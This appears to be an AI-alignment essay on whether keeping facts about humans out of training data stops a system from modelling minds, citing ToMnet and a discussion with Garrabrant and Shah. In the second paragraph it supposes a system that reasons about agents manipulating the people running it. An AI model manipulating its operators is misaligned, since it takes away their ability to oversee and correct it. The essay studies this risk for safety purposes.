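Excluding facts about humans from the training data isn't enough to show that a system has no models of minds. If its virtual world contains other agents that compete for resources or see only part of their surroundings, a system that learns to predict them may come to represent goals and false beliefs. ToMnet was trained only on simulated agents in grid worlds, and it still learned to predict what they would do when they hadn't seen a change in their surroundings. A system with such representations would have much of what it takes to understand humans, even if it had been trained on no facts about them.

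In the discussion with Garrabrant and Shah, a participant pointed out that a system that reasons about agents in general might try to manipulate whoever is running it without knowing that they are human. Garrabrant agreed that thinking about agents in general is scary, though less so than thinking about humans. He was unsure whether a system could do anything very powerful without thinking about agents. Shah thought that a plan to exclude the reasoning behind deception should probably exclude reasoning about agents too.

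A lack of human data protects people less if the system has a general model of agents that can adapt quickly to humans. ToMnet's predictions got worse for kinds of agents outside its training, and humans would be a new kind for a system trained only with simulated agents. Developers could measure how many examples of human behavior such a system needs before it predicts people's mistakes, and compare that with the number needed by a system trained in the same virtual world without any other agents. If the system trained with other agents needs far fewer examples, the lack of human data protects people only until that system has received that many.
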